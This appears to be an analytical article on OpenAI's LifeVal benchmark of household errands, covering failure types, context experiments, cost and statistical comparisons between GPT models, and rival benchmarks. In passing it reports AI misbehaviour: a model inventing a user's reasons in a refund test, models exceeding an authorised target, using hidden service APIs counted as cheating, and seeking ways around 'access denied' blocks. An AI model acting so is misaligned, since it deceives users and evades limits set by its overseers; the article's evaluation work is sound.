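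A parent should put anything the child can't do without, such as an allergy plan or care until six, in the request itself. Given the results on old conversations, the parent shouldn't count on the model to find these needs there. If the recommendation doesn't mention one of them, the parent should ask the school about it.

Finally, parents should read the application before the model sends it. In the refund test by Vals AI, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash made up reasons why the user couldn't complete a bank's identity checks, including that she was abroad. If a model made up something similar about where a child lives, the family could lose the place. After the model submits the application, parents should look for a confirmation from the school, which is better evidence than the model's message that it has finished.

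## Which tasks scored lower and why

Press reports don't identify the tasks that lowered GPT-6 Astra's average to 80.6%. 杨 gives the model's scores on three sample tasks, all above 90%, while 박정환 and 新智元 describe eight more without giving scores.

### The scores on sample tasks

A dash in the table means none of these reports gives a score. The last column is a guess at the closest of the 14 categories in OpenAI's survey.

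| Sample task | GPT-6 Astra's score | Closest survey category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Organising volunteers before a flood | 98.0% | Volunteer activities |
| Choosing a kindergarten after a move | 93.1% | Caring for and helping others |
| Planning meals for a parent with diabetes | 90.4% | Caring for and helping others |
| Searching for a home in Luzerne County, Pennsylvania | – | Personal care, which includes buying property |
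| Applying for food assistance in Texas | – | Government services |
| Booking tickets for a show in Ann Arbor, Michigan | – | Socialising and leisure |
| Reviewing answers to the LSAT, the law school entrance test | – | Education |
| Watching a match remotely with a grandmother | – | Socialising and leisure |
| Summarising a medical history for a new doctor | – | Personal care, which includes health services |
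| Shortlisting nannies | – | Caring for and helping others |
| Finding a flight from Chicago to Geneva | – | Travelling |

The three known scores are a poor guide to the other 166 tasks. The model's average on those tasks alone is still 80.4%. If it did as well on half of them as on the three samples, it averaged only about 67% on the other half. It could even have scored zero on 32 tasks and almost perfectly on the rest. The real spread is probably narrower, because LifeVal gives partial credit and many failures take away only some of an attempt's points.

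OpenAI doesn't give scores by category in its paper either. The paper's table of categories lists only what Americans would pay for help with each one. Household activities, such as managing money and repairing the home, account for $505 billion a year and caring for others for $329 billion, together nearly half of the $1.7 trillion total. If GPT-6 Astra were weak at household finances and strong at organising volunteers, a category worth $100 billion, it would be less useful than its average score suggests.

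Average scores for the smaller categories wouldn't be very reliable. OpenAI aimed to collect tasks in proportion to what people would pay for help with them. If the final 169 tasks kept those proportions, about 49 concern household activities but only four or five concern government services. Scoring zero instead of full marks on a single benefits application would then lower the government average by at least 20 percentage points.

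Some scores are lower by design, because OpenAI's reviewers checked that each task was difficult enough. LifeVal therefore leaves out the easiest errands, which probably makes the average lower than it would be for typical requests. The paper doesn't explain how reviewers judged difficulty. If they picked tasks that an older model failed, the test would contain too many of that model's weak spots, and newer models could improve faster on it than on everyday errands in general.

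### How the models lose points

OpenAI charted each model's failures by type. The height of a model's bar is the average of 1 minus the grade, so it shows points lost rather than the number of failed attempts. An attempt graded 0.9, for example, counts as a loss of only 0.1. GPT-6 Astra averaged 80.6%, so it lost 19.4 points out of 100.

The paper discusses four kinds of failure. The examples in the table are invented.

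| OpenAI's label | Where it occurs | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incorrect information or recommendation | The most stable failure across the models | The model shortlists a nanny who smokes |
| Required action not completed | More common with GPT-6 Astra | The model fills in a form but doesn't submit it |
| Reported inability to find or verify information | More common with GPT-6 Astra | The model reports that it couldn't confirm a school's fees |
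| No final answer | Only GPT-5.2, when it ran out of tokens | The model reads 40 house listings and stops before recommending one |

GPT-5.2's problem was using up its token allowance on searching and clicking, which left nothing for the answer. None of the later models failed this way. OpenAI attributes the higher scores since GPT-5.2 to better training in computer use, browser use and connectors.

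#### Wrong information

新智元 calls wrong information GPT-6 Astra's biggest weakness. But OpenAI writes in the text of the paper that this failure was the most stable across models, which does not mean it was common.

Still, 新智元 may well be right, because a failure that stays the same size makes up a larger share of a model's losses as training removes other failures. If wrong information took 8 points out of 100 off every model's score, it would account for about 16% of the 50.7 points GPT-5.2 lost and about 41% of GPT-6 Astra's losses.

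It is also the most dangerous of the four for a user, because it is the hardest to notice. A user can easily spot a missing answer or a message that the model couldn't find something, but a wrong income limit in a tidy report looks just like a correct one.

OpenAI's explanation is that models often miss key information in the user's personal conversations. That would explain advice that is sensible in general but wrong for this user, such as a peanut dish for someone allergic to peanuts, but not a misread web page or an error in adding up costs. OpenAI doesn't break down wrong information by cause, so it's unclear how much comes from missing something in the user's conversations.

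#### Unfinished actions

OpenAI links GPT-6 Astra's unfinished actions and reports of unverified information to the model being its "most aligned model yet". An aligned model behaves as its users and developers intend. OpenAI seems to mean that GPT-6 Astra stops where an earlier model would have continued, for instance before sending an application in the user's name.

A result on the model's launch page fits this explanation. OpenAI tested what models do when a task is difficult or impossible, without the safeguards used in its products. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is only indirect evidence about errands, because staying within a target in such a test is quite different from deciding whether to press "submit" on a school application.

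Poor computer skills can't easily explain why GPT-6 Astra left more of these actions unfinished than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Astra still fails at a good deal of on-screen work, but it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, compared with 65.7% for Sol.

OpenAI's explanation is therefore plausible, but also the more flattering one, and the paper doesn't test it. A simple test would be to count how many unfinished attempts ended with a request for the user's approval and how many with a website error.

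Some of the increase may be an improvement. If a rubric requires a school's monthly fee, inventing the fee loses as many points as leaving it out and explaining that it couldn't be found. The second answer is much better for the parent, who then knows to phone the school. GPT-6 Astra lost slightly fewer points overall than GPT-5.6, so if it lost more to unfinished actions and unverified information, it must have lost fewer in other ways. It may now flag missing information where earlier models guessed.

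#### Zeros for cheating

Attempts that score zero for cheating also lower the average. OpenAI counts any use of a simulated service's internal APIs as cheating. These APIs let software read or change the service's data without going through the pages a person would see. OpenAI reasons that real websites are unlikely to leave them open, so a model that relied on them would fail outside the test.

A few zeros can make an easy task look hard. If a model usually scored 90% on a task but got a zero for using an internal API in one of five attempts, its score on that task would be 72%. These zeros may explain some of the low scores, but OpenAI doesn't mention them in its discussion of failures, so there is no way to tell how many.

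### What happened when OpenAI removed the context

OpenAI tested how much the models depend on information about the user. It gave the tasks to one model, which the paper doesn't name, under four conditions and at different levels of reasoning effort.

The experiment treats the user's past conversations and saved memories separately from the other part of the task context, which OpenAI calls "additional task context". These are essential details that the task's writer supplied because the model couldn't find them in the ChatGPT data, in the attached files or on the web.

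| Condition | Result |
| --- | --- |
| All the information in place | The baseline |
| Past conversations and memories removed | A much smaller drop than from removing the additional details |
| Additional details removed | A substantial drop at every level of reasoning effort |
| Additional details moved into past conversations | About as large a drop as from removing them |

In the text, OpenAI gives no figure for the overall drop. The comparison to falling off a cliff is from 新智元's article, not from OpenAI.

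The model scored lower after OpenAI removed the details, which shows that it relies on them. Because the details were missing, the drop isn't evidence that the model is bad at finding them. 新智元 nevertheless treats the result as a sign that AI models are forgetful.

The better evidence for forgetfulness is that when OpenAI moved the details into old conversations, the score fell about as far as it did when they were missing. The model must have made very little use of the facts in its chat history, even though they were all still available.

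The requirements that depended only on the additional details give a rough idea of the size of this effect. The model's success rate fell from 55.8% to 41.5%, so it lost about a quarter of its successes just because the facts were in a different place.

This comparison is fair because the requirements stayed the same. Comparisons between sources are less reliable. For example, the success rates of 47.8% for saved memories and 33.3% for past conversations come from different requirements, some of which may have been harder for other reasons.

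The model still met 41.5% of the requirements, even if it hardly used the moved facts, probably because a model can often satisfy a requirement without knowing the fact behind it. For example, a model that has never learned that a user hates long drives may still recommend a home close to work, because most people would want one.

OpenAI also examined requirements that supposedly depended only on past conversations and that the model had met every time. In every case, the model could have found the information elsewhere in the task or inferred it from the conversations' titles. These successes are therefore not evidence that the model can find a fact inside a conversation. But the check covered only requirements the model always met, so the model may have found some facts inside conversations in other attempts.

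The paper includes one of the model's keyword searches, apparently for a graduate student with questions about registration and funding. The model searched the student's files and conversations for eight terms, including "student loan", "dissertation credits" and "registration", and kept only the first 300 lines of results. In a long chat history, a common word like "registration" could fill all 300 lines before the search reached the relevant message.

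More reasoning effort doesn't seem to solve the problem. Removing the additional details lowered scores at every effort level, and GPT-6 Astra's own average rose by only 1.9 percentage points between xhigh and max, about a tenth of the points it was losing.

The experiment may apply less to GPT-6 Astra if OpenAI ran it on an older model, which might search conversations less well. But OpenAI says its models in general often miss information in conversations, and it doesn't exempt GPT-6 Astra.

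The additional details are the part of the context that ordinary users are least likely to provide. Unless the model asks for them, these users may get results closer to the reduced scores in the experiment than to the headline average.

### How a benefits application could lose points

OpenAI explains failures only in general terms, so any explanation of a low score on a particular task is inference. The failures it describes suggest that tasks are harder for the model when the important facts are in old chats or when the task ends with an action in the user's name. Reviewing LSAT answers therefore looks fairly easy, because the answers are probably in a file and the user mainly wants an explanation. The home search looks harder because it depends on personal preferences and changing listings.

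Several features of the Texas application for food assistance could lower a score. The following attempt and its rubric are invented, because the real ones aren't public. Each of the five requirements is worth four points.

| Requirement | What the model does | Points lost | Kind of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List everyone in the household | Lists them correctly | 0 | None |
| Report all income | Includes the main job but misses weekend cleaning work that the user mentioned in an old chat | 4 | Incorrect information |
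| State housing costs | Enters the rent but reports that it can't verify the electricity bill | 2 | Reported inability to verify |
| Attach the documents | Attaches them correctly | 0 | None |
| Submit the application | Stops to ask for approval | 4 | Required action not completed |

The attempt earns 10 of 20 points, or 50%. It loses the same number of points for leaving out income as for not submitting the form, but the missing income could be much more serious for the applicant. The state could pay too much and later ask for the money back, whereas submitting the form takes a minute once the applicant has read it.

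If the model had submitted the form without asking, its score would have risen to 70%, but Texas would have received an application with the wrong income. Stopping gave the applicant a chance to notice the mistake. If the rubric awarded the last four points for a form that is ready to sign, this attempt would also score 70%.

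## How GPT-6 Astra compares with OpenAI's other models

GPT-6 Astra has the highest score of the five models at xhigh effort, but it leads its predecessor, GPT-5.6, by only 0.6 percentage points. At max effort, GPT-5.6 scores very slightly higher and costs about half as much.

### The scores at xhigh effort

박정환 took the scores and release dates in this table from the data behind OpenAI's chart. He calculated the gains from unrounded scores, so two gains differ by 0.1 from those calculated from the rounded scores. The last column shows what share of the previous model's shortfall from 100% each model made up.

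| Model | Release date | Score | Gain in percentage points | Share of the shortfall made up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 49.3% | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 73.0% | 23.8 | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 77.4% | 4.4 | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 80.0% | 2.5 | 11% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 80.6% | 0.6 | 3% |

About three quarters of the total gain came with GPT-5.4, and each later release added less than the one before. Differences in the time between releases don't explain the slowdown. GPT-5.4 improved on GPT-5.2 by about two points for every week between their releases, while GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 by less than 0.1 points a week.

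Gains usually shrink as scores approach 100%, because fewer points are left to gain. The figures in the last column adjust for this, and they fall just as steadily. 新智元 writes that these scores show AI progress breaking away from linear growth, but they depart from a straight line only because they are flattening.

GPT-6 Astra's gains on other tests vary widely. OpenAI's launch page reports that Astra more than doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, but barely beat Sol on LifeSciBench and on the web-browsing test BrowseComp. LifeVal may have a practical ceiling somewhat below 100%. For example, if the grader wrongly failed 5% of the requirements that a model met, even a perfect model would score 95%. The two newest models score almost the same at max effort, which would fit such a limit but could easily be a coincidence.

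### What OpenAI's training explains

OpenAI attributes the rise since GPT-5.2 to better training in browser use, computer use and connectors. It doesn't say how much each contributed or, as 박정환 notes, explain any single model's improvement. 新智元 places the turning point at GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, but only GPT-5.4 stands out in the scores.

The explanation is plausible, because LifeVal's tasks require a lot of clicking, typing and reading web pages. But newer models differ from older ones in many ways. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also credits work on pre-training (the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data), reinforcement learning and alignment. OpenAI could isolate the effect of connector training by comparing the gains on tasks that need connectors with the gains on tasks that don't.

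Part of the jump to GPT-5.4 came from fixing a specific problem: GPT-5.2 sometimes ran out of tokens before it gave an answer, and none of the later models did. If every such attempt scored zero and this happened on a tenth of GPT-5.2's attempts, avoiding it would have raised the model's score by about 5.5 points. It would have had to happen on about a third of attempts to account for the whole jump. The real share isn't public, so this problem could explain anything from a small part of the gain to most of it.

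GPT-5.2 might then have done better with a larger token allowance, which might account for part of the improvement. It is still fair to count the failures against GPT-5.2, since an assistant that needs hundreds of clicks to fill in a form is worse at that task.

OpenAI promotes GPT-6 Astra as the best computer-use model in the world, but it scored only slightly higher than GPT-5.6 on LifeVal. Difficulty operating a browser is therefore probably no longer the main limit on the newest models' scores. The failures OpenAI describes support this, because getting better at using a browser would do little to help a model that misses a fact in an old conversation or stops to ask for approval.

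### Cost, tokens and time at equal effort

In its caption for the cost chart, OpenAI says GPT-5.6 performs about as well overall as GPT-6 for roughly half the estimated cost. The scores and costs in the next table come from 박정환. The prices come from a short news brief by OODA Loop, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*, and those for GPT-5.6 apply to Sol, the most capable of its three versions. The model reads input tokens and generates output tokens.

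| At max effort | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 82.6% | 82.5% | 1.00 |
| Estimated cost per attempt | $9.65 | $20.04 | 2.08 |
| Price per million input tokens | $4 | $10 | 2.50 |
| Price per million output tokens | $20 | $50 | 2.50 |

At equal effort, GPT-6 Astra costs between 1.9 and 2.4 times as much per attempt as GPT-5.6, depending on the level. The ratio is always below 2.5, which suggests that Astra uses somewhat fewer tokens:

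cost ratio = price ratio × token ratio

At max effort, Astra cost 2.08 times as much as GPT-5.6 to run, and its price per token is 2.5 times as high, so it used about 17% fewer tokens, with each kind of token weighted by its price. An agent resends much of the same text to the model at every step, and OpenAI charges less for text it has recently processed. OODA Loop reports that this discount is the same for both models, so it doesn't affect the calculation. At the other effort levels, the same calculation shows that Astra used between 4% and 24% fewer tokens.

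The result depends on which prices OpenAI used in its estimates. Willison's *GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 SVG reasoning-effort comparison* lists an older price for Sol of $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. At those prices, Astra must have used 4% to 25% more tokens than GPT-5.6 at max effort to cost 2.08 times as much.

The lower prices fit better with other evidence on token use. Willison asked both models for the same drawing, written as code, at each level of effort. Astra generated fewer tokens than Sol at four of the five levels, including 12,638 against 16,180 at max, but 6% more at high. One drawing is very weak evidence about errands, but a larger comparison also suggests that Astra uses fewer tokens. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra cost about 60% more than Sol at max effort on its general index of model ability. Since Astra's prices are 2.5 times as high,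 that implies it used about a third fewer tokens.

Astra's token savings therefore seem smaller on LifeVal than on that index. This could be because an agent doing errands has to read a lot of web pages, files and forms. Thinking more concisely saves output tokens, but it doesn't shorten what the model has to read, such as a school's enrolment page.

GPT-6 Astra is probably faster as well. OpenAI estimates that it takes about 40 minutes per task on the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0, compared with about 75 for Sol. On another test, Mind2Web, OpenAI reports that tasks finish 1.9 times as fast, although part of that speedup comes from an update to the software that runs the model. The speedup on LifeVal may be smaller, since some of its tasks involve more reading and writing than clicking.

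### Choosing between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

On these figures, GPT-5.6 is the better choice for a developer who wants an assistant for errands. A thousand attempts a month at max effort would cost about $9,650 with GPT-5.6 and $20,040 with GPT-6 Astra, and LifeVal's average scores don't justify the extra $10,390.

Astra could still be slightly better, since the scores are uncertain. If it were really one percentage point ahead, and the value of a result rose in proportion to its grade, the extra $10.39 per attempt would pay off only on tasks worth more than about $1,039 each. Choosing a kindergarten might be worth that much to a family, but a week's meal plan would not.

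The developer could also run GPT-5.6 twice and let the user pick the better result. Two attempts cost $19.30, which is less than one with Astra. This works well for a shortlist of nannies or a travel plan, but it is a bad idea for anything the model submits, because two applications for the same benefit could cause trouble.

Raising the effort level looks like a better use of money than changing the model. GPT-5.6 gains 2.6 points between xhigh and max. In Willison's drawing test, that step doubled the number of tokens Sol generated. If the cost of LifeVal tasks rises in the same way, GPT-5.6 costs roughly $4.80 per attempt at xhigh, and moving to max adds about $4.80 more. Switching from there to Astra at max costs another $10 and brings no measurable improvement.

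Most ChatGPT users don't pay per attempt. OpenAI includes GPT-6 Astra in the usage allowances of its paid subscriptions and sells credits for use beyond them. A subscriber who rarely reaches the limit can ignore the API cost and choose a model by speed or quality. Developers can pay double for a fast mode that makes Astra up to twice as fast, which would raise the cost of an attempt at max effort to about $40.

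Safety is another good reason to choose Astra, and it has little to do with the LifeVal average. OpenAI's launch page gives results from an internal safety test that used computer tasks selected to provoke bad behaviour. The rate of bad outcomes was 22.0% for Sol and 2.4% for Astra. With automatic review of the models' actions, the rates were 4.3% and 1.8%. Someone who gives an agent access to a bank account may reasonably pay twice as much for Astra's lower rate, although ordinary errands should provoke much less bad behaviour than these tasks did.

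The averages could also hide differences between the models on particular kinds of errand. For a developer building an assistant only for benefits applications, trying both models on 20 or 30 real forms would be more useful than comparing their scores over all 169 tasks.

### Whether the 0.6-point lead means anything

The lead at xhigh effort is small enough that it could easily be luck. One source of luck is the choice of tasks. If OpenAI had written another 169 tasks in the same way, GPT-6 Astra would have averaged a little more or less than 80.6% on them. The typical size of this variation, called the standard error, is the standard deviation of the task scores divided by 13, the square root of the number of tasks.

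The standard deviation isn't public, but it can't exceed a certain limit. Grades run from 0 to 1, so for a given average, the scores are most spread out when every task gets either 0 or 1. With an average of 0.806, this gives

largest standard deviation = √(0.806 × 0.194) = 0.395

largest standard error = 0.395 / 13 = 0.030

The standard error is therefore at most about 3.0 percentage points. A 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, or at most about 6 points on each side of 80.6%. The actual range is almost certainly narrower, because many tasks get partial credit. If the standard deviation were 25 points, for example, the range would extend just under 4 points on each side.

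Ranges of a few points are normal for tests of this kind. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, a set of public rankings, lists them next to the scores. On APEX-1, which covers professional tasks such as banking and law, Gemini 4 Argon scored 81.1% with a margin of 2.0 points, and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.0% with a margin of 2.1.

However, this calculation overstates the uncertainty when comparing two models. GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra did the same tasks, so an unusually hard set would have lowered both scores. A paired comparison removes this shared effect by subtracting GPT-5.6's score from Astra's on each task. The average of the 169 differences is Astra's lead of 0.6 points, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √169, or 13.

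A common rule of thumb is that a lead is hard to explain by chance if it is at least two standard errors. A lead of 0.6 points would meet that threshold only if the standard error were 0.3 points or less. The differences between the models on individual tasks would then need a standard deviation of no more than 0.3 × 13 = 3.9 points.

That would require the two models to get nearly identical scores on almost every task. Suppose Astra scored 17 points higher than GPT-5.6 on eight tasks, 17 points lower on two, and the same on the other 159. Its lead would be 0.6 points and the standard deviation would be 4.1, which is too high. A 52-point difference on a single task would also push the standard deviation over the limit.

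The real differences are very likely larger than that. GPT-6 Astra's greater tendency to leave actions unfinished should by itself move many task scores up or down, and the AI grader adds errors. If the standard deviation were 15 points, the 95% range for Astra's lead would be about −1.7 to +2.9 points. Astra could be clearly better than GPT-5.6 on errands like these, or somewhat worse.

The same rule gives a limit for each of the earlier gains.

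| Comparison | Gain in points | Gain reaches two standard errors if the task differences have a standard deviation of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 23.8 | Any possible size |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 4.4 | About 29 points or less |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 | 2.5 | About 16 points or less |
| GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra | 0.6 | 3.9 points or less |

GPT-6 Astra's average gain of 23.8 points over GPT-5.4 is more than three standard errors, however the task scores are distributed, because the standard deviation of the per-task differences can't be higher than about 97 points. Its gain over GPT-5.5 is probably real too, but its gain over GPT-5.6 is less certain.

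The confidence intervals in OpenAI's paper are useful for judging one model's average at a time, but they don't establish whether Astra is better than GPT-5.6, because they don't account for both models having done the same tasks. Two intervals can overlap even if one model is slightly better on nearly every task. OpenAI could answer the question by publishing a confidence interval for the difference between the models' averages, or both models' scores on each task.

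#### Luck in the attempts

If the comparison is only about these 169 tasks, the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty, but each model's grades still vary between attempts. Suppose the grades for repeated attempts at a task have a standard deviation of 20 points and each model made three attempts per task. The standard error of the lead would be about 1.3 points, or twice the lead. Reducing the standard error to 0.3 points would require about 53 attempts per task with each model.

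The scores at max effort are a rough second test of whether Astra is better at errands, and there it is 0.1 points behind. If it had a solid advantage, it would more likely have stayed ahead.

GPT-5.6 grades both models, and more attempts wouldn't remove any bias in its grading. If it scores its own work even slightly too high, Astra's true lead is larger than 0.6 points. If it scores its own work slightly too low, GPT-5.6 may be ahead. OpenAI compared the grader with people only on GPT-5.5's work, so that check doesn't show which way such a bias would go. The two models are probably about equally good at LifeVal's tasks.

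### The models missing from the chart

OpenAI's chart was out of date when it appeared on 2 November. 박정환 points out that it leaves out GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which came out on 22 September, and GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI announced a week after those two. The chart also doesn't show which version of GPT-5.6 OpenAI tested. The cost ratio fits GPT-5.6 Sol best, since the smaller versions, Terra and Luna, are much cheaper.

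For most people choosing a model, the omission of the smaller ones matters more. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Sol 59 points on its general index, Terra 55 and Luna 51, all at max effort. Terra cost about 50% less per task than Sol, and Luna about 80% less. If the same savings applied to everyday tasks, an attempt would cost roughly $5 with Terra and $2 with Luna. Both would probably score lower on LifeVal, but a slightly worse result at a fifth of the price could be better value for planning meals or comparing flights.

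LifeVal's published scores don't cover GPT-6.2 Astra either, which OpenAI released later in November. Before the release, 新智元 predicted that this model would eventually fix the weaknesses LifeVal had exposed. The shrinking gains in the chart give little support for that prediction, though a change in how the model searches old conversations could produce another jump. If the task differences again had a standard deviation of 15 points, GPT-6.2 Astra would need to score about 83% at xhigh effort before its lead over GPT-6 Astra was hard to attribute to chance.

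## What outside evidence adds

As of early November 2026, all LifeVal scores came from OpenAI and covered only its own models, not those from Anthropic, Google or other developers. The tasks aren't public, as 박정환 notes, so nobody outside the company could rerun the test.

Without scores for other companies' models, it is hard to tell whether GPT-6 Astra's 80.6% is good for a current model. OpenAI could have tested its rivals' models itself, as it did for the same launch when it ran several of Anthropic's models on its internal test of safety in computer use. LifeVal would need some adapting, because part of the task context consists of ChatGPT conversations and memories.

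### What private tasks protect against

The main reason to withhold a test is that published tasks end up in training data. If the rubric for the kindergarten task were online, a later model could learn which school earns the points without getting better at choosing schools. LifeVal's tasks also draw on real people's ChatGPT histories, which OpenAI might be reluctant to publish even with identifying details removed.

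Independent testers are also relying more on private tests. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of private tests in its general index to 40% to make it harder for AI companies to game the results. It has since raised the weight to 45%.

However, this protection depends on who holds the tasks. Artificial Analysis and the automation company Zapier keep a private set of 657 business tasks, and neither developed the leading models they test. OpenAI holds LifeVal's tasks and also developed the models that have scores. Secrecy keeps the tasks from Anthropic and Google, but their models have no LifeVal scores. OpenAI may well have kept the tasks out of its training data, but readers can't check.

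OpenAI released 220 of the 1,320 tasks in *GDPval*, its test of paid work. Artificial Analysis (2026) built its own version from the released data and ran models from several companies on it. GPT-6 Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, a result OpenAI had no commercial reason to look for.

Releasing the same share of LifeVal would mean publishing about 28 tasks. If task scores had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, an average over 28 tasks would be uncertain by about 9 points either way. That margin is far too large to rank GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, but the average would show whether a rival's model scored around 50% or 80%. Readers could also check whether the rubrics reward what a parent or a benefits applicant would care about.

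### How the score could rise faster than the ability

OpenAI used LifeVal for a year to decide what to improve in the models it then scored. This can inflate a score even if no model trains on the tasks. Suppose several LifeVal tasks involve forms that reject dates in the wrong format. Engineers notice the failures and add training on date fields, and the scores on those tasks go up. The improvement is real, but everyday websites have thousands of such quirks and 169 tasks can contain only a few, so fixing those few raises the score much more than it raises the model's general usefulness.

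Choosing the version of a model that scores highest tends to inflate its score through luck. For example, if OpenAI ran ten equally good versions three times on every task, and repeated attempts at a task had a standard deviation of 20 points, the highest-scoring version would on average score about 1.4 points above its true level. A fresh run of the chosen version would remove that luck, but not any advantage from suiting these particular tasks.

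Longer answers can also earn more points because they have more chances to meet a requirement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes this problem in HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers for clinicians. OpenAI corrects for length on that test, which lowers GPT-5.5's score from 57.2 to 51.8 and GPT-6 Astra's from 68.2 to 64.7. LifeVal also awards points for each requirement met, so long reports could have the same advantage unless OpenAI makes a similar correction.

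#### The case that the training carries over

Filling in a form takes much the same skills whether or not the form is in LifeVal, so training in browser and computer use should also help with errands outside the test. GPT-6 Astra's results on other tests support this. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right button or field on a screen, OpenAI reports 92.7% for Astra and 76.9% for Sol. Astra also leads on OSWorld 2.0.

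AutomationBench-AA, Artificial Analysis's version of a Zapier test, provides better evidence because it uses the 657 private tasks. Astra scored 69% and Sol 60%. Its agents work through APIs, so the test is closer to LifeVal's connector tasks than to tasks that involve clicking through a website.

AutomationBench also gives some reason to trust the scores OpenAI publishes. OpenAI's launch page lists 41.4% for Astra and 31.4% for Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis found that Astra completed every objective without breaking a rule in 41.6% of workflows, and Fable 5.1 in 32.1%. The two sets of scores appear to use the same measure, and they differ by less than one percentage point for each model.

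#### Evidence that would settle it

OpenAI could write new tasks after a model has finished training and compare its scores on the old and new sets. Suppose GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released only a few months after it started using LifeVal, scored 49% on the old tasks and 47% on the new ones, while GPT-6 Astra scored 81% and 71%. GPT-5.2's two-point drop would suggest that the new tasks are slightly harder, so about eight of the ten points Astra lost would probably reflect improvements that only helped on the old tasks. If both models lost two points, the gains since GPT-5.2 would seem to carry over to new tasks.

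OpenAI already uses this approach for safety. After training Astra, it built a test of what models do when something blocks their work, such as an "access denied" message. OpenAI found that, at max effort, Sol looked for a way around the block in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Astra's better behaviour can't come from practice on those tasks.

Researchers could also check whether models that improve on LifeVal improve on tests that OpenAI didn't use during development. OpenAI made this comparison for its medical tests and found that gains on HealthBench Professional predicted gains elsewhere much better than those on older versions of HealthBench. Rivals' LifeVal scores would help too. If Anthropic's models matched OpenAI's on independent tests of errands but trailed by 15 points on LifeVal, OpenAI's models would probably be unusually well fitted to LifeVal.

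### Two independent tests of everyday help

Two other tests cover similar tasks, and both give much lower scores than LifeVal. Neither included GPT-6 Astra, but each included one of the older OpenAI models in the LifeVal chart.

| | LifeVal | VibeLifeBench | CL-bench Life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | 169 | 200 | 405 |
| What a task involves | One request, with up to eight hours to complete it | A situation that develops over a median of 29 simulated days | Questions about chats, notes or logs supplied with the task |
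| Tools | Simulated services and an offline copy of the web | 22 simulated services | None |
| Score | Average grade, with partial credit | Average grade, with partial credit | Share of tasks with every requirement met |
| Models tested | Five, all from OpenAI | Seven, from six companies | Ten, from ten companies |
| Highest score | 82.6% (GPT-5.6 at max effort) | 32.5% (Claude Opus 5) | 19.3% (GPT-5.4) |
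| An OpenAI model on both tests | – | GPT-5.5: 30.1%, against 77.4% on LifeVal | GPT-5.4: 19.3%, against 73.0% on LifeVal |

#### VibeLifeBench

*VibeLifeBench* (2026), a test from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu and Evolvent AI, measures whether an assistant can look after something for weeks. In one task, a user plans a 20-day trip to Japan with their parents. The model isn't told that the mother's passport will expire too soon for entry, that the diabetic father needs a doctor's letter to carry insulin on board, or that an email requesting a visa fee is a phishing attempt.

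The simulated world also changes while the model is idle. About a fifth of the 7,453 scripted events happen without a notification. For example, a flight delay appears in the booking system, and the model only finds out if it checks the booking again.

All seven models scored between 21.1% and 32.5%, averaged over three runs of each task. GPT-5.5 came second with 30.1%. Its scores by subject ranged from 60.2% on shopping to 13.5% on rental problems, such as disputes with a landlord. It passed 47.4% of checks in the first third of each task's timeline and 33.1% in the last third.

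The large gap between the *VibeLifeBench* results and GPT-5.5's 77.4% on LifeVal is more likely due to the difference in tasks than to stricter counting, because both tests give partial credit. LifeVal tests whether a model can do an errand it is given, while *VibeLifeBench* also tests whether the model notices that something needs doing. A good LifeVal score is therefore weak evidence that a parent could leave a model in charge of a school application for a month.

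The low scores may still exaggerate how badly the models would serve a user. No model passed more than a handful of the checks that required a particular kind of lasting record, such as a running log that links one stage to the next. *VibeLifeBench* treats this as a failure of persistence, which is partly right, but a user might be happy with an assistant that made the right booking and kept untidy notes. All the models also ran in the same general-purpose software, which may suit some better than others.

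#### CL-bench Life

*CL-bench Life* tests a narrower skill, making sense of messy personal material. Tencent and Fudan University built it by hand, spending about 13 hours on each set of material and its tasks. A model might have to work out from a long group chat when and where a book club agreed to meet, or find the biggest drain on someone's money in four months of bank statements. The model gets all the information it needs, so it doesn't have to search for more.

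The ten models solved 13.8% of the tasks on average. Tencent's own model came fourth, so the test doesn't seem to favour the company that made it.

GPT-5.4's 19.3% looks terrible next to its 73.0% on LifeVal, but the two numbers count different things. A single missed requirement fails a *CL-bench Life* task. When the researchers counted a task as solved if the model met at least 60% of its requirements, GPT-5.4's rate rose to about 77%. Its average grade under LifeVal's kind of scoring must therefore have been at least

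0.193 × 100% + (0.77 − 0.193) × 60% ≈ 54%

and could have been as high as about 91%. GPT-5.4's LifeVal score is well within that range, so *CL-bench Life* doesn't show that LifeVal is too easy or its grader too generous. It does show how rarely a model with a respectable average gets everything right.

GPT-6 Astra shows the same pattern on AutomationBench-AA, where its average score was 68.5% but it completed only 41.6% of the workflows in full. If the ratio between these two figures were the same on LifeVal, about half of Astra's attempts would be flawless. This is only a rough guess, because business workflows differ from household errands.

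The errors in *CL-bench Life* also suggest that better search of old conversations would only partly solve the problem of models missing personal details in LifeVal. OpenAI's experiments suggest that models often fail to find the relevant message in those conversations. In *CL-bench Life*, the model was always given the message, yet GPT-5.4 misread or wrongly combined the information in 79.7% of its failed answers and overlooked some of it in 36.0% (an answer could do both). With the bank statements, it correctly identified spending at convenience stores as the main drain but got the monthly totals wrong.

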